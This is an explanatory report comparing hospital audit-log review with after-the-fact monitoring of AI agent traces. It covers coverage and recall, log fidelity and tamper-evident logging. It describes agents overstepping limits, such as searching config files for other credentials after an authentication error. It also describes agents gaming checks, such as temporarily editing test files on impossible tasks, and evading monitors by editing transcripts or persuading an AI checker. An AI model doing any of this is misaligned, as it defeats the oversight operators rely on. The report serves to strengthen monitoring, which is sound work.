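# Does reviewing AI agents' activity logs after the fact catch misbehavior? Evidence from hospital access audits and agent monitoring

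## What is after-the-fact log review, and why compare agents with hospital staff?

After-the-fact log review means examining records of computer activity after the activity has ended, usually to find out whether someone misused access they legitimately had. These records, called audit logs, are time-stamped lists of who or what did which action on which data. Hospitals review them to protect electronic patient records, and companies that run AI agents now do something similar. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands or query databases. The audit log of one agent run is called an agent trace. It contains the instructions, the tool calls, their results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

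In hospitals, "audit" usually means reading the access log, but AI researchers often use the word for tests on a model before release. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, distinguishes auditing models before deployment from monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. After-the-fact review covers the investigations and any monitoring done after an action is complete.

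### Why hospitals let staff in and check later

Hospitals let far more employees open a given patient's record than will ever need it, keep a log, and hope to detect misuse afterwards. They do this because nobody can list in advance which employees will need each record. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, give the example of a patient whose record a nurse, a physician, a radiologist and a surgeon all open for good reasons, and they note that residents and medical students change departments as often as once a week. A list that is too strict is also harmful, because it may lock out the doctor treating the patient.

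Other countries also use this arrangement. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, a comparison of Denmark, Estonia and Australia, describes national systems that log all activity and let patients read the log. Denmark also sends patients a letter when a doctor with no recorded treatment relationship has opened their data.

Break-the-glass is a middle option between refusing access and simply granting it. Before a restricted patient record opens, a screen warns the user, asks for a reason and logs the access for possible audit. It is commonly used for coworkers' records. Hospital employees and their families often receive care at the hospital where the employee works, so colleagues may be able to open their records (Henry, 2025, *Myth or fact?*). According to the American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the user has to authenticate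 again and document a specific business reason, and designated security or compliance staff track each access. HL7, an organisation that writes standards for health data, lists the audit record of such an access as a separate entry in its model of what a records system should do.

A break-the-glass screen slows users down but lets in anyone who completes it. It warns them before they open the record and captures a stated reason that a reviewer can check later. The screen takes up clinicians' time, which is why the AMA advises against putting it in front of every employee's record. The AMA adds that US privacy law requires reasonable steps to limit access but no particular mechanism.

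### The same choice for agents

An operator of AI agents can likewise check each action before it happens, or let the agent work and read the trace later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the trade-off for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In its original default mode, Claude Code asked users to approve each command or file change, and users who saw many prompts stopped paying close attention to them. A sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little harm, is safer, but someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Turning the prompts off takes no effort but offers no protection. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human approval becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

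Anthropic responded by automating the check. In auto mode, a second language model reads the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. By design, the automated check skips a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, including plain file reads, so if an agent reads a file it should not have, someone will probably have to notice afterwards.

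The comparison with hospitals is weaker when it comes to refusing access. Refusing a clinician may leave a patient untreated, whereas refusing an agent usually just delays it a little. In auto mode, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to look for a safer path, then continues working. Operators therefore have less reason than hospitals to grant broad access. Reviewing logs late is also riskier with agents. A nurse's improper viewing of a record can't be undone either, but agents can delete, send and overwrite data as well as read it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes backups, where the data is gone by the time the log alerts an operator.

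### Four steps and two cases

In *A Model of Security Monitoring* (1989), the computer scientist Matt Bishop distinguished logging, which is making a record, from auditing, which is analysing it. He divided auditing into reduction, analysis and notification, and explained them with the example of a secured building where a guard signs people in and out. At the end of the day, a clerk strikes out everyone who has both entered and left, checks whether the people still inside may stay overnight, and calls the security office about anyone who may not. In plainer words, the four steps are record, select, judge and act. Two invented cases show what each step involves.

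Hospital staff and AI agents can both leave logs of what they do. When a nurse opens the record of a coworker who is a patient on another ward, the hospital's system logs the access. In the University of Michigan system that Fabbri and LeFevre examined, an entry held the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. Similarly, a coding agent asked to repair a failing test might open a file of credentials (passwords and keys that give access to other services) that it doesn't need for the repair. The agent's log, or trace, would hold the engineer's request, the call that read the file and the contents returned. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of agent action that belong in such a record: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and the delegation of work.

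**Select.** The Michigan system alone collected more than 4 million entries in one week, far too many for anyone to read. Some method has to mark the entries worth reviewing, and each mark is called a flag. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines the access log with personnel data and raises an alert in cases such as an employee opening the record of a coworker, a relative or a neighbor. The nurse's entry would probably raise an alert. For the agent, the company might write a rule that flags any read of a file with a telltale name. It might also give the whole trace to an LLM judge, a language model that reads a trace and judges whether it shows misbehavior.

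**Judge.** A flag is only a reason to investigate, so someone must then decide whether the access was improper. In a hospital, this is the job of a privacy officer, the employee who investigates suspected improper access. The nurse may have been covering a shift on the coworker's ward that evening. The privacy officer would need the staffing roster to check, because the access log alone wouldn't show it.

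The agent's file read is harder to interpret. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it misunderstands what its action will affect, someone has planted hostile instructions in text that it read, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. A log line recording one file read is consistent with all four. The surrounding lines narrow down the reason by showing whether the agent had just hit a login error and whether it went on to use the key. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking.

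**Act.** If the privacy office at UNC Health finds that the access had a work-related purpose, it takes no further action. If the access looks improper, the office follows the hospital's policies on investigations and sanctions. The software company can't discipline an agent in the ordinary sense, but it can replace the exposed keys, shut the agent out of that folder, or report the behavior to the model's developer.

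### Measuring a review

Reviews can fail at any of these steps, and four measures help tell the failures apart. In a hypothetical log of 10,000 entries, 20 are improper, and a reviewer reviews 4,000 of the 10,000.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Examined, not flagged | 2 | 3,938 | 3,940 |
| Never examined | 12 | 5,988 | 6,000 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

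Coverage is the share of logged activity that a human or automated reviewer examines, here 40%. The base rate is the share of all activity that is misbehavior, here 20 entries in 10,000, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of misbehavior that the review finds, here 6 of 20, or 30%. Precision is the share of flagged entries that are misbehavior, here 6 of 60, or 10%. When misbehavior is this rare, even a careful reviewer can raise mostly false alarms.

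Recall is the easiest of these measures to misread. The reviewer caught six of the eight improper entries among those it examined, or 75%. Another twelve were in the part of the log that nobody opened, so recall for the whole log was 30%. An operator who wants to know how much goes unnoticed needs the whole-log figure, but an experiment that gives a reviewer every trace will produce a figure like the 75%.

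In a real log review, most of the table's values are unknown. Investigators follow up on flagged entries, so they learn the precision of the flags fairly directly. They do not learn how many improper entries they missed unless someone plants known cases in the log or checks a random sample of the unflagged entries.

### Three uses of a log

A log can serve one purpose well and another badly. *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, names as purposes detecting intrusions, reconstructing events after a problem, and promoting proper behavior by holding individuals accountable. This report adapts these to finding misbehavior that nobody yet suspects, reconstructing an incident that somebody already knows about, and deterring misbehavior.

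Logs can hold the evidence needed to reconstruct misconduct without anyone detecting it. *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a booklet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes such a case in Florida. From late 2009 to mid-2011, an emergency-room registration employee searched patient records for car accident victims and sold their details to a manager of chiropractic clinics. The log recorded his searches, but nobody noticed them. In July 2011 the hospital fired him for opening the record of a physician who had been shot dead in one of its parking garages, but it did not check his other log entries. The scheme was discovered only after a nurse at the hospital complained that a stranger had telephoned about her daughter's accident.

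From then on the log was very useful. Investigators found that someone using the man's account had viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients, while colleagues in the same job normally opened about 12,100 records. Because employees shared passwords, the hospital matched the entries against payroll records to show that he had been on shift. The entries also showed that he had left most screens within a second but stayed longer on those of accident victims. Together with bank and telephone records, this evidence led to a guilty plea. The hospital had the entries all along but no reason to look at them. A complaint provides a reason by identifying a patient, a date and perhaps a name. Lawyers work from a similar starting point when they use logs in malpractice suits, for example to establish when a clinician first saw a note, as *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems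 in Anesthesia* describes.

Deterrence differs from both because it depends on what people expect. NIST states that users are less likely to try to get around security policy if they know that a log will record their actions, though its bulletin offers no measurements. In principle, a log that nobody reads could deter staff as long as they believe somebody reads it. Deterrence can be specific, where a person or agent that was caught or warned does not repeat the act, or general, where those never caught refrain because they expect review. The Florida case is only one example, but it is not encouraging about general deterrence. After the hospital fired the employee, the clinic manager recruited the employee's wife, who also worked there, and the scheme went on.

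### Where agents differ from clinicians

The hospital evidence is useful because it comes from real workplaces, but agents differ from hospital staff in several ways that limit how far it applies to them. Some of these differences could make log review more effective for agents than for staff, and others could make it less effective.

Agents differ from hospital staff most obviously in speed and volume. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the person responsible for an agent cannot supervise each act at the pace at which the agent works. A hospital that catches a snooping employee after a month has probably still prevented some later snooping, but an agent may have finished its task, and done any damage, before anyone opens the log. Unlike a privacy officer, an automated reviewer can work at a pace comparable to the agent's.

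Many agents are also copies of one model, so if one run searches for credentials, other runs with similar instructions may well do the same. A single finding can therefore be much more informative than catching one nurse looking up a coworker, from which a hospital can infer little about its other nurses. But comparison with peers, which made the Florida employee stand out, is less effective if all the peers share the fault. Agents' identities can also be hard to track. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and acquire new credentials.

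Agent traces may include the agent's written reasoning, which hospital logs lack. The closest hospital equivalent is the reason a user types into a break-the-glass screen. Written reasoning could make the judging step much easier, since a reviewer might be able to read why the agent opened a file, but it could also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its automated check evaluates an action, to keep the agent from talking the checker into a bad decision.

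According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning. A hospital privacy officer may sympathise with a nurse, but an AI reviewer can be a copy of the agent it checks. The reviewer may share the agent's blind spots or be too lenient with work that resembles its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines a version of this concern, that a model judges the same action differently when the action appears to be its own.

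Finally, an agent has no job or licence to lose. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that penalties work on human agents through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that the problem with an AI agent is often competence rather than motivation. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a narrower claim, that a sanction imposed after the event has no demonstrated effect on the agent's next act. Part of the difficulty is that a call to a language model often retains nothing from earlier calls unless developers build a way to carry it over, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes. If developers one day gave agents a lasting stake in their own reputation or survival, the threat of review could affect them more as it does people. The same paper doubts that this would make them safer, because an agent with something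 to protect might also hide its defects.

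## Do the logs record what a reviewer needs?

A reviewer can judge only what the log contains, and only if nobody has altered it. *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), describes hospital logs in detail, though its data are old. Between October 2012 and January 2013, the office surveyed 864 hospitals that had received federal payments for adopting electronic records, and 95% responded. The hospitals described their own systems and nobody checked their answers, so the figures may be too favorable.

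| What hospitals reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The log records user, date and time | 100% |
| The log records the type of access (creating, editing or viewing) | 96% |
| The log records the original author when someone enters data on another's behalf | 67% |
| The log records the user's network address | 61% |
| The log records each time someone disables it | 61% |
| The log records how data were entered, such as typing or copy-paste | 44% |
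| The hospital can delete the log | 44% |
| The hospital can disable the log | 33% |
| The hospital can edit the log | 11% |

To catch snooping, such as a nurse opening a coworker's record, a reviewer most needs the user, time and type of access, and nearly every hospital logged them. The method of entry matters more for billing fraud, the inspector general's main concern, because a doctor can paste an old note to support a bill for work that nobody did. The logs mostly lacked a reason for the access. Only 27% of hospitals asked for one even before a user exported, transferred or printed a record, so a privacy officer usually had to look for the reason elsewhere.

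Hospitals said they let only a few people, such as system administrators or the software vendor, delete or disable the logs. The figures on deleting and disabling are still worrying, but they don't mean that nurses could erase records of their own activity. All four vendors that the inspector general interviewed said nobody could disable the log in their products, but a third of hospitals said they could. One of the vendors added that a programmer could disable or delete it anyway.

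Some hospitals also discard old logs. Two thirds of hospitals kept theirs indefinitely, but 5% kept them for a year or less. The Florida employee's searches went on for more than a year, so a hospital that kept logs for only a year would have discarded the records of the earliest searches before anyone investigated.

### What certification now requires

US certification rules now address the deletion and disabling of audit logs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of the health department, runs a voluntary certification program for records software. One of its criteria for audit logs, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, requires the software to log actions by default. If logging can be switched off, only a limited set of users may do so. The software must not change, overwrite or delete entries, and it must detect alterations made from outside,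 for example by someone who breaks into the database through the operating system. A hospital may still purge old logs once the legal retention period ends.

ONC asks for only modest detail. A log passes if it shows that a user opened a patient's medication list, even if it doesn't show which drug the user looked at. That is enough to catch most snooping. A bigger weakness is that developers only have to attest that their product meets the criterion, and the certifying body checks only that they have attested. The evidence on hospital logs therefore still consists largely of unverified claims by the people who run or sell them.

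ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the main criterion on tamper-resistant logs for removal, along with the one on audit reports. The final rule, published in October 2026, cut 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34 and kept every privacy and security requirement, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). If so, it kept the audit-log criteria.

### What an agent's log has to contain

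A hospital log entry can be short because records software offers a limited menu of actions, and "viewed lab reports" means much the same thing every time. An agent's tool call can run almost any command or query, so the name of the tool tells a reviewer very little. For this reason, *Auditable Agents* distinguishes whether an action appears in the log at all from whether enough detail survives to reconstruct it. It proposes a metric for each:

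- **Action coverage rate** is the share of relevant actions for which the log holds at least one piece of information. It says nothing about whether anyone reads the log, unlike coverage as defined earlier.
- **Record fidelity** is the share of the necessary details that the log preserves, averaged over the actions that appear in it.

In the paper's example, an agent calls a database, and the log records the call but not the query or the data returned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes ten such calls and that reconstructing each one requires four details: the time, tool, query and result. The log records eight of the calls, with only the time and tool for each. The action coverage rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Record fidelity is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and the two missing calls do not lower it because it is averaged over only the logged calls.

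Even 50% is too high here, because the formula gives every detail equal weight, and the missing query and result are the ones the reviewer needs most. Without them, the reviewer knows that the agent used the database at least eight times, but not whether it looked up one customer or copied the whole customer list. An operator would do better to start with the rules it wants to enforce and identify the details needed to check each one.

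According to *Auditable Agents*, a reviewer who checks a log against a rule can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the log's format has no field for the query, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent followed any rule about which customers it may look up, however many events the log holds. Later analysis can't recover an unrecorded detail unless it left a trace elsewhere.

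The order of events matters too. In another of the paper's examples, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. A policy check had blocked the first draft, so the agent reworded it and got a person's approval before sending it. If the log omits the blocked draft and the approval, a reviewer can't tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the policy.

Recording every tool call still leaves gaps. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran coding agents on programming tasks, some of them impossible to pass honestly, and recorded each call from outside the isolated environment where the agent worked. In one run the operating system counted an attempt to use the network that appeared in no transcript. A routine command checking for updates probably caused it. In three other runs the agent temporarily changed a test file, which the call-by-call record showed but the finished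 files did not. The records also lacked the model's written reasoning, an unusually useful part of an agent trace, because the developer's interface leaves it out by default, so operators can't assume they will have it.

Experts recommend that AI agents' logs record much more than hospital logs do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Their report on agents is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. It also cites the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. However, a log of every query and result also contains any customer data or passwords that passed through it, which makes it worth stealing. A hospital log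 that records only "medication list" avoids much of this problem.

*Auditable Agents* compared published tools and frameworks on whether an auditor could reconstruct actions, follow a run from start to finish, check whether the agent followed the rules, assign responsibility and trust the record. None did all five, and only two protected records in a way that would reveal tampering. The paper also reports 617 security weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects, nearly two thirds of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These weaknesses are indirect evidence about logging, because an insecure project may still keep good logs. The researchers found them with their own scanner and did not examine commercial systems, which may be better.

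The 2013 survey, despite its faults, gives a rough idea of what hospital logs contained. *Auditable Agents* offers a way to produce comparable figures for agents, but it does not report an action coverage rate or record fidelity for any deployed agent.

### Who did it?

A log entry names an account, but that may not identify the person responsible, as the shared passwords at the Florida hospital showed. Network addresses can help by showing which computer someone used, but only 61% of hospitals in the 2013 survey logged them. When an assistant enters a note for a doctor, a reviewer needs both names, but a third of hospitals did not report recording the original author.

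This problem is routine with agents because they nearly always act for someone else. If a coding agent logs in to a database with an engineer's own credentials, the database records the engineer's name. A reviewer who has only that log can't tell whether the engineer or the agent ran a query. Agents that share one account create the same confusion as employees who share a password.

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity and record whose authority it acts on. Bengio and colleagues describe early versions of this. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can verify that a request came from the agent. The website would still need other information to know which user asked for the action.

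Sub-agents, which take tasks from other agents, lengthen the chain between an action and whoever started it. *Auditable Agents* describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run. A reviewer might then blame B when the fault lay in A's instructions. The paper measures this with attribution completeness, the share of relevant actions for which the log preserves every link back to whoever started the action.

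Even the researchers' own logging tool, Aegis, records the component that made a call and its session, but not the full chain above that component. Someone has to join the logs of different agents, and Bengio and colleagues assign that job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. When agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only its own part of the trace.

Reconstructing the chain afterwards is a poor substitute for recording it at the time. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With all identifying labels removed, agent-level attribution was only about 21% to 24% accurate. The alternatives reached 4% at most, but even the better result would be a weak basis for blaming a particular agent.

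### Making tampering visible

A detailed log doesn't help a reviewer if the agent under review can rewrite it. A nurse normally can't access the hospital's audit log. A coding agent's access is often more like that of the hospital's system administrator, because the agent works on the same computer that stores its transcript and has permission to change files there.

Tamper-evident logging makes changes detectable, though it does not prevent them. Engineers build it up in three steps, each of which covers a weakness in the one before:

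1. **Append-only storage.** The logging system accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones. This stops ordinary users, but the protection depends on the storage system enforcing its own rule. Someone who gains control of that system may be able to change an entry without leaving a mark.

2. **A chain of hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a piece of data. Changing even one character gives a different fingerprint, and finding two entries with the same one is practically impossible. The system computes each entry's hash from its contents together with the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value built into entry 41, and the chain breaks there. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards and produce a new chain that looks intact.

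3. **Signatures made outside the agent's reach.** A separate program signs the entries with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures, but only the holder of the secret key can make new ones. If the key is on a machine that the agent can't reach, the agent can't produce a valid replacement for an entry it has changed.

ONC's certification criterion corresponds roughly to the second step, since it requires software to detect alterations and encourages hashing. A signature shows that an entry hasn't changed since the program signed it, but not that the entry was accurate or that the log captured everything. Signing an old log also can't rule out earlier edits.

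Ghosh's *Truthgate* study includes a small demonstration that used scripted programs in place of AI agents and a keyword search in place of an LLM judge. The search missed the misbehavior when it was run on a copy of the transcript that the agent could edit. The signed record still contained the actions, and the same search also caught the misbehavior in an unsigned copy stored where the agent couldn't edit it. Most of the benefit for detection therefore came from moving the log, while the signature guards against later changes. A real language model might have noticed something odd in the edited copy, so the demonstration shows that a judge relying on an editable log can fail, but not how often.

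Ghosh then tested whether a real model would tamper with its transcript if it could. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did so in 40 runs on impossible tasks. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Half the runs included a notice that a reviewer would read the transcript, along with its location, but the model didn't open the folder in any run. Ghosh concludes that the model did not look, rather than that it looked and held back. The test is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave if it noticed the opportunity or had more to hide.

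Operators can protect their logs without waiting for a better estimate. In tests reported in *Auditable Agents*, Aegis checked each tool call and wrote a signed, hash-chained record of it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a call to a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds. It is harder to keep the signing key away from the agent and to prove to outsiders that the agent had no access to it. Ghosh's signer ran outside the agent's environment, but the signed records do not prove that the agent couldn't reach the keys, so an outside auditor would have to trust Ghosh's account.

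## How much of the log does anyone review?

Software can scan every entry in a hospital's access log, but people investigate only a tiny fraction of them. The University of Michigan's 4 million entries a week come to almost 600,000 a day. Fabbri and LeFevre wrote in 2011 that hospitals had few tools for finding misuse in logs of that size. They commonly searched the log by hand after a complaint, or monitored the records of famous patients.

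Checking who opens famous patients' records makes some sense, because those records attract snoopers. In 2008, hospital employees improperly opened Britney Spears's records. But if hospitals check only those records, they depend on complaints to catch snooping on everyone else, and patients can complain only if they suspect something. When the HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed hospitals in 2012 and 2013, only 9% offered features such as letting patients see who had opened their record. Even patients who can see the list may struggle to spot improper access, since it includes many people they don't know, such as the radiologist who read their x-ray.

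### Many accesses, few investigations

The best published figures on daily volume come from *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which used Vanderbilt University Medical Center's access logs for 56 working days in 2017. Employees made about 192,000 accesses a day, counting all of one employee's views of one patient on one day as one access. The hospital's rules flagged an access if the employee and patient shared a last name or home address, worked in the same department, or lived within half a mile of each other.

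These rules produced about 461 alerts per working day, roughly one for every 400 accesses. In 197 of them, the only connection was a shared last name, and in another 140 it was living nearby. According to Yan and colleagues, most alerts in practice are false alarms, and organisations typically get far more than they can audit.

If a privacy officer spent five minutes on each alert, 461 alerts would take about 38 hours, a full day's work for about five people. Checking all 192,000 accesses at one minute each would take about 400 people a full day. The paper doesn't report how many alerts Vanderbilt's staff actually investigated. Its model of how to divide up audits uses an assumed 30 to 70 a day, or 7% to 15% of the alerts.

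Monitoring software at Johns Hopkins analysed more than 30 million accesses a day and sent suspicious ones to the privacy office, which investigated 20 to 40 cases a month, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018). That is about one case for every 22 to 45 million accesses. In roughly two and a half years with the software, the office had identified 237 violations, or about eight a month.

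Johns Hopkins's daily count is more than 150 times Vanderbilt's, probably because Johns Hopkins counts many separate actions where Vanderbilt would count one access. The share of accesses that people investigate therefore can't be compared between the two hospitals.

A hospital can truthfully report 100% automated coverage while its staff investigate almost nothing and its software misses whole types of snooping. Johns Hopkins's software covered essentially every access, and Becker's Hospital Review describes a machine-learning tool at Beaumont Health in Michigan that can also monitor each access an employee makes. But a rule checks an access only for specific patterns. None of Vanderbilt's four rules would flag an employee who looked up a former partner with a different surname, workplace and neighborhood.

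### How often hospitals look

In the inspector general's survey, 95% of hospitals reported analysing their logs, 46% did so monthly, and 26% did so only as needed. Hospitals in the last group probably wait for a complaint or other suspicion, so they can use the logs to reconstruct an incident but will rarely uncover one that nobody suspects.

Even if these self-reported answers are accurate, "analysing" a log could mean anything from screening every entry to looking up who opened one patient's record. The hospitals reported too few staff, too little training and no user guides from the software vendors, and some said they could not interpret the data. One vendor said hospitals generally didn't know all the features of their logs.

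The inspector general's staff also visited eight hospitals. All eight checked their logs for privacy violations, such as employees opening the records of celebrities, relatives or colleagues. None checked them for billing fraud, although the logs might have helped detect it. So a hospital that reviews its log regularly may still be looking for only one kind of misconduct.

CMS reports that in a 2013 Minnesota survey, only about 34% of hospitals and 57% of clinics monitored or audited unauthorized access in response to alerts from their records systems. This doesn't contradict the 95% figure, because a hospital can analyse its log without automatic alerts, but it suggests that many hospitals had no routine way of being alerted to suspicious entries. Both surveys are more than a decade old, and the Johns Hopkins and Beaumont examples suggest that at least large hospital systems have since automated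 much of this work.

Frequent reviews can still miss misbehavior for a long time if each one examines only a small part of the log. Suppose a hospital audits its log every month, each audit has a 5% chance of including any of a particular employee's improper accesses, and the auditor recognises every improper access that comes up. The employee has a 54% chance of going a year undetected (0.95¹²). Auditing twice a month, with the same 5% chance per audit, would lower that to 29%, while keeping the audits monthly but raising the chance to 20% would lower it to 7%.

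### What US law requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals to review their logs but doesn't specify how much or how often. Hospitals must "regularly review records of information system activity", such as audit logs, access reports and reports tracking security incidents (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021, title 45, section 164.308).

Section 164.312, as quoted in SecurityMetrics' *What Are HIPAA Compliant System Logs?*, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information. According to *Information System Activity Review Overview*, a policy page from MU Health Care, the University of Missouri's health system, section 164.312 requires systems that can log activity, while section 164.308 requires a process for reviewing the logs.

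Hospitals can interpret both "regularly" and "activity" broadly. The health department's guidance, HHS (2017), describes audit trails that cover log-on attempts, the devices people used and the records they opened. A hospital could check failed log-ons every week, which helps against outside attackers, but rarely look for employees who log in normally and open records they shouldn't.

The department published a proposed revision, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), in the Federal Register in January 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), hospitals would have to patch critical software weaknesses within 15 days, be able to restore lost systems within 72 hours, and have an annual audit of their compliance with the rule. The summary includes no deadline or frequency for activity review, only a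 statement that hospitals should fit the review to their own plan for managing risk. The annual audit could reveal that a hospital never reviews its logs, but it is not itself a review of them.

Hospitals do not have to follow the proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule yet. According to *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS has moved the target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action. The firm expects only the less controversial proposals to be adopted. The revision was still pending in November 2026, when the EHR Association, a trade association for makers of health records software, published *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). The existing rule remains in force, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* page.

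The association objects to other parts of the proposal, which would tell hospitals to follow "authoritative" standards for passwords and current ones for encryption without naming the standards. It argues that hospitals would have to guess what compliance means and that enforcement would be uneven. A similar objection applies to the requirement to "regularly review" logs. But a fixed review rate might not suit both a small clinic and Johns Hopkins, and hospitals could meet it by checking whichever entries were quickest to clear.

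### Penalties for not looking

Regulators can punish a hospital for neglecting its logs even without a fixed review rate. In February 2017, the health department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the Security Rule, announced that Memorial Healthcare System in Florida had paid $5.5 million to settle such a case. Someone had used a login belonging to a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open records daily from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting about 80,000 people. The regulator found that Memorial had not regularly reviewed system activity, although its own risk analyses had identified the problem several times between 2007 and 2012.

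Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State paid a $240,000 settlement in 2023 after 23 emergency-department security guards opened patients' records without a work reason. This case is weaker evidence about log review, because the settlement focused on the hospital's risk analysis, policies and training.

In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 after dozens of employees had looked at a well-known person's record without needing to. The authority objected that the hospital did not check often enough who was opening which records, and that its login process was too weak. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

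In all three cases, the regulator acted after employees or outsiders had misused records. It is much less likely to notice hospitals that neglect their logs but have had no known breach. So although the penalties give hospitals a reason to review their logs, they are weak evidence of how many do.

### How long misuse can last

According to CMS, the Florida registration employee was able to sell accident victims' details for so long because the hospital failed to monitor employees' access. CMS says the scheme lasted three years, but the dates it gives, late 2009 to October 2011, span about two.

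A simple check, such as a monthly list of the employees who had opened the most records, would probably have exposed him. He viewed about 63 times as many patients' details as his colleagues did, so at his average pace he would have passed a colleague's total for the whole period in less than two weeks. Many of the patients whose records he opened were also in emergency rooms where he didn't work, and the FBI learned from interviews that registration staff rarely had a reason to open such records.

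The hospital discovered the scheme by investigating one complaint. It first checked who had opened the record of the nurse's daughter, and found that the employee's wife and another colleague had done so improperly. It then searched the log for other suspicious access and found thousands of records opened from a terminal that the employee had used. Investigators identified more than 12,000 accident victims whose records he had opened improperly. He, his wife and the clinic manager pleaded guilty, with the log as evidence against them.

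CMS, citing the Minnesota survey, says hospitals most often discover unauthorized access through patient complaints. Routine audits sometimes find it without a complaint, but they can be slow. HIPAA Journal, a trade news site, describes two cases in which health organisations found improper access during routine log audits. In both, employees had by then been looking at patients' records for more than 12 months. One case involved several employees and the records of a celebrity, which are among those hospitals tend to watch most closely.

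Some cases last even longer. Healthcare IT Skills' *Is It Ever OK To Look at Others' Medical Records?* describes an IT employee at University Hospitals in Cleveland who had been snooping in medical records since 2011. The hospital notified almost 700 patients in December 2014. Like most IT staff, the employee potentially had access to nearly everything.

These cases show that large-scale misuse can continue for a year or more in a hospital that logs every access. We can't infer from them how long snooping usually lasts, because long schemes with many victims are more likely to make the news than a single improper look that a privacy officer catches within a week. Undiscovered cases are also missing, and some of those may have lasted longer.

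### What agent operators do

There is less public evidence about how agent operators review their traces, and much of it comes from AI developers describing their own systems. OpenAI, for instance, reports that automated reviewers cover its own agents almost completely. OpenAI is probably not typical, because a company that develops models can run an automated reviewer more cheaply than its customers can and has a research interest in finding misbehavior.

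An ordinary company's agents could easily produce a log comparable in size to a hospital's. If they ran 500 tasks a day with 200 tool calls each, they would make 100,000 calls a day, about half of Vanderbilt's daily accesses. Many of those calls would take longer to judge than a record access. An LLM judge could read them all, but if it flagged just 0.5% of them, the company would still need enough people to check 500 flags a day, slightly more than Vanderbilt's rules produced.

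A company could also do what a quarter of hospitals did and open the traces only when something seems wrong. This is probably a worse strategy for agents than for hospitals. Users will complain if an agent deletes their files or breaks their website, just as the nurse in Florida complained about the phone call, but someone whose data an agent needlessly read will usually have no way of knowing. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most misbehavior that causes no visible damage, such as an agent searching for credentials and never using them.

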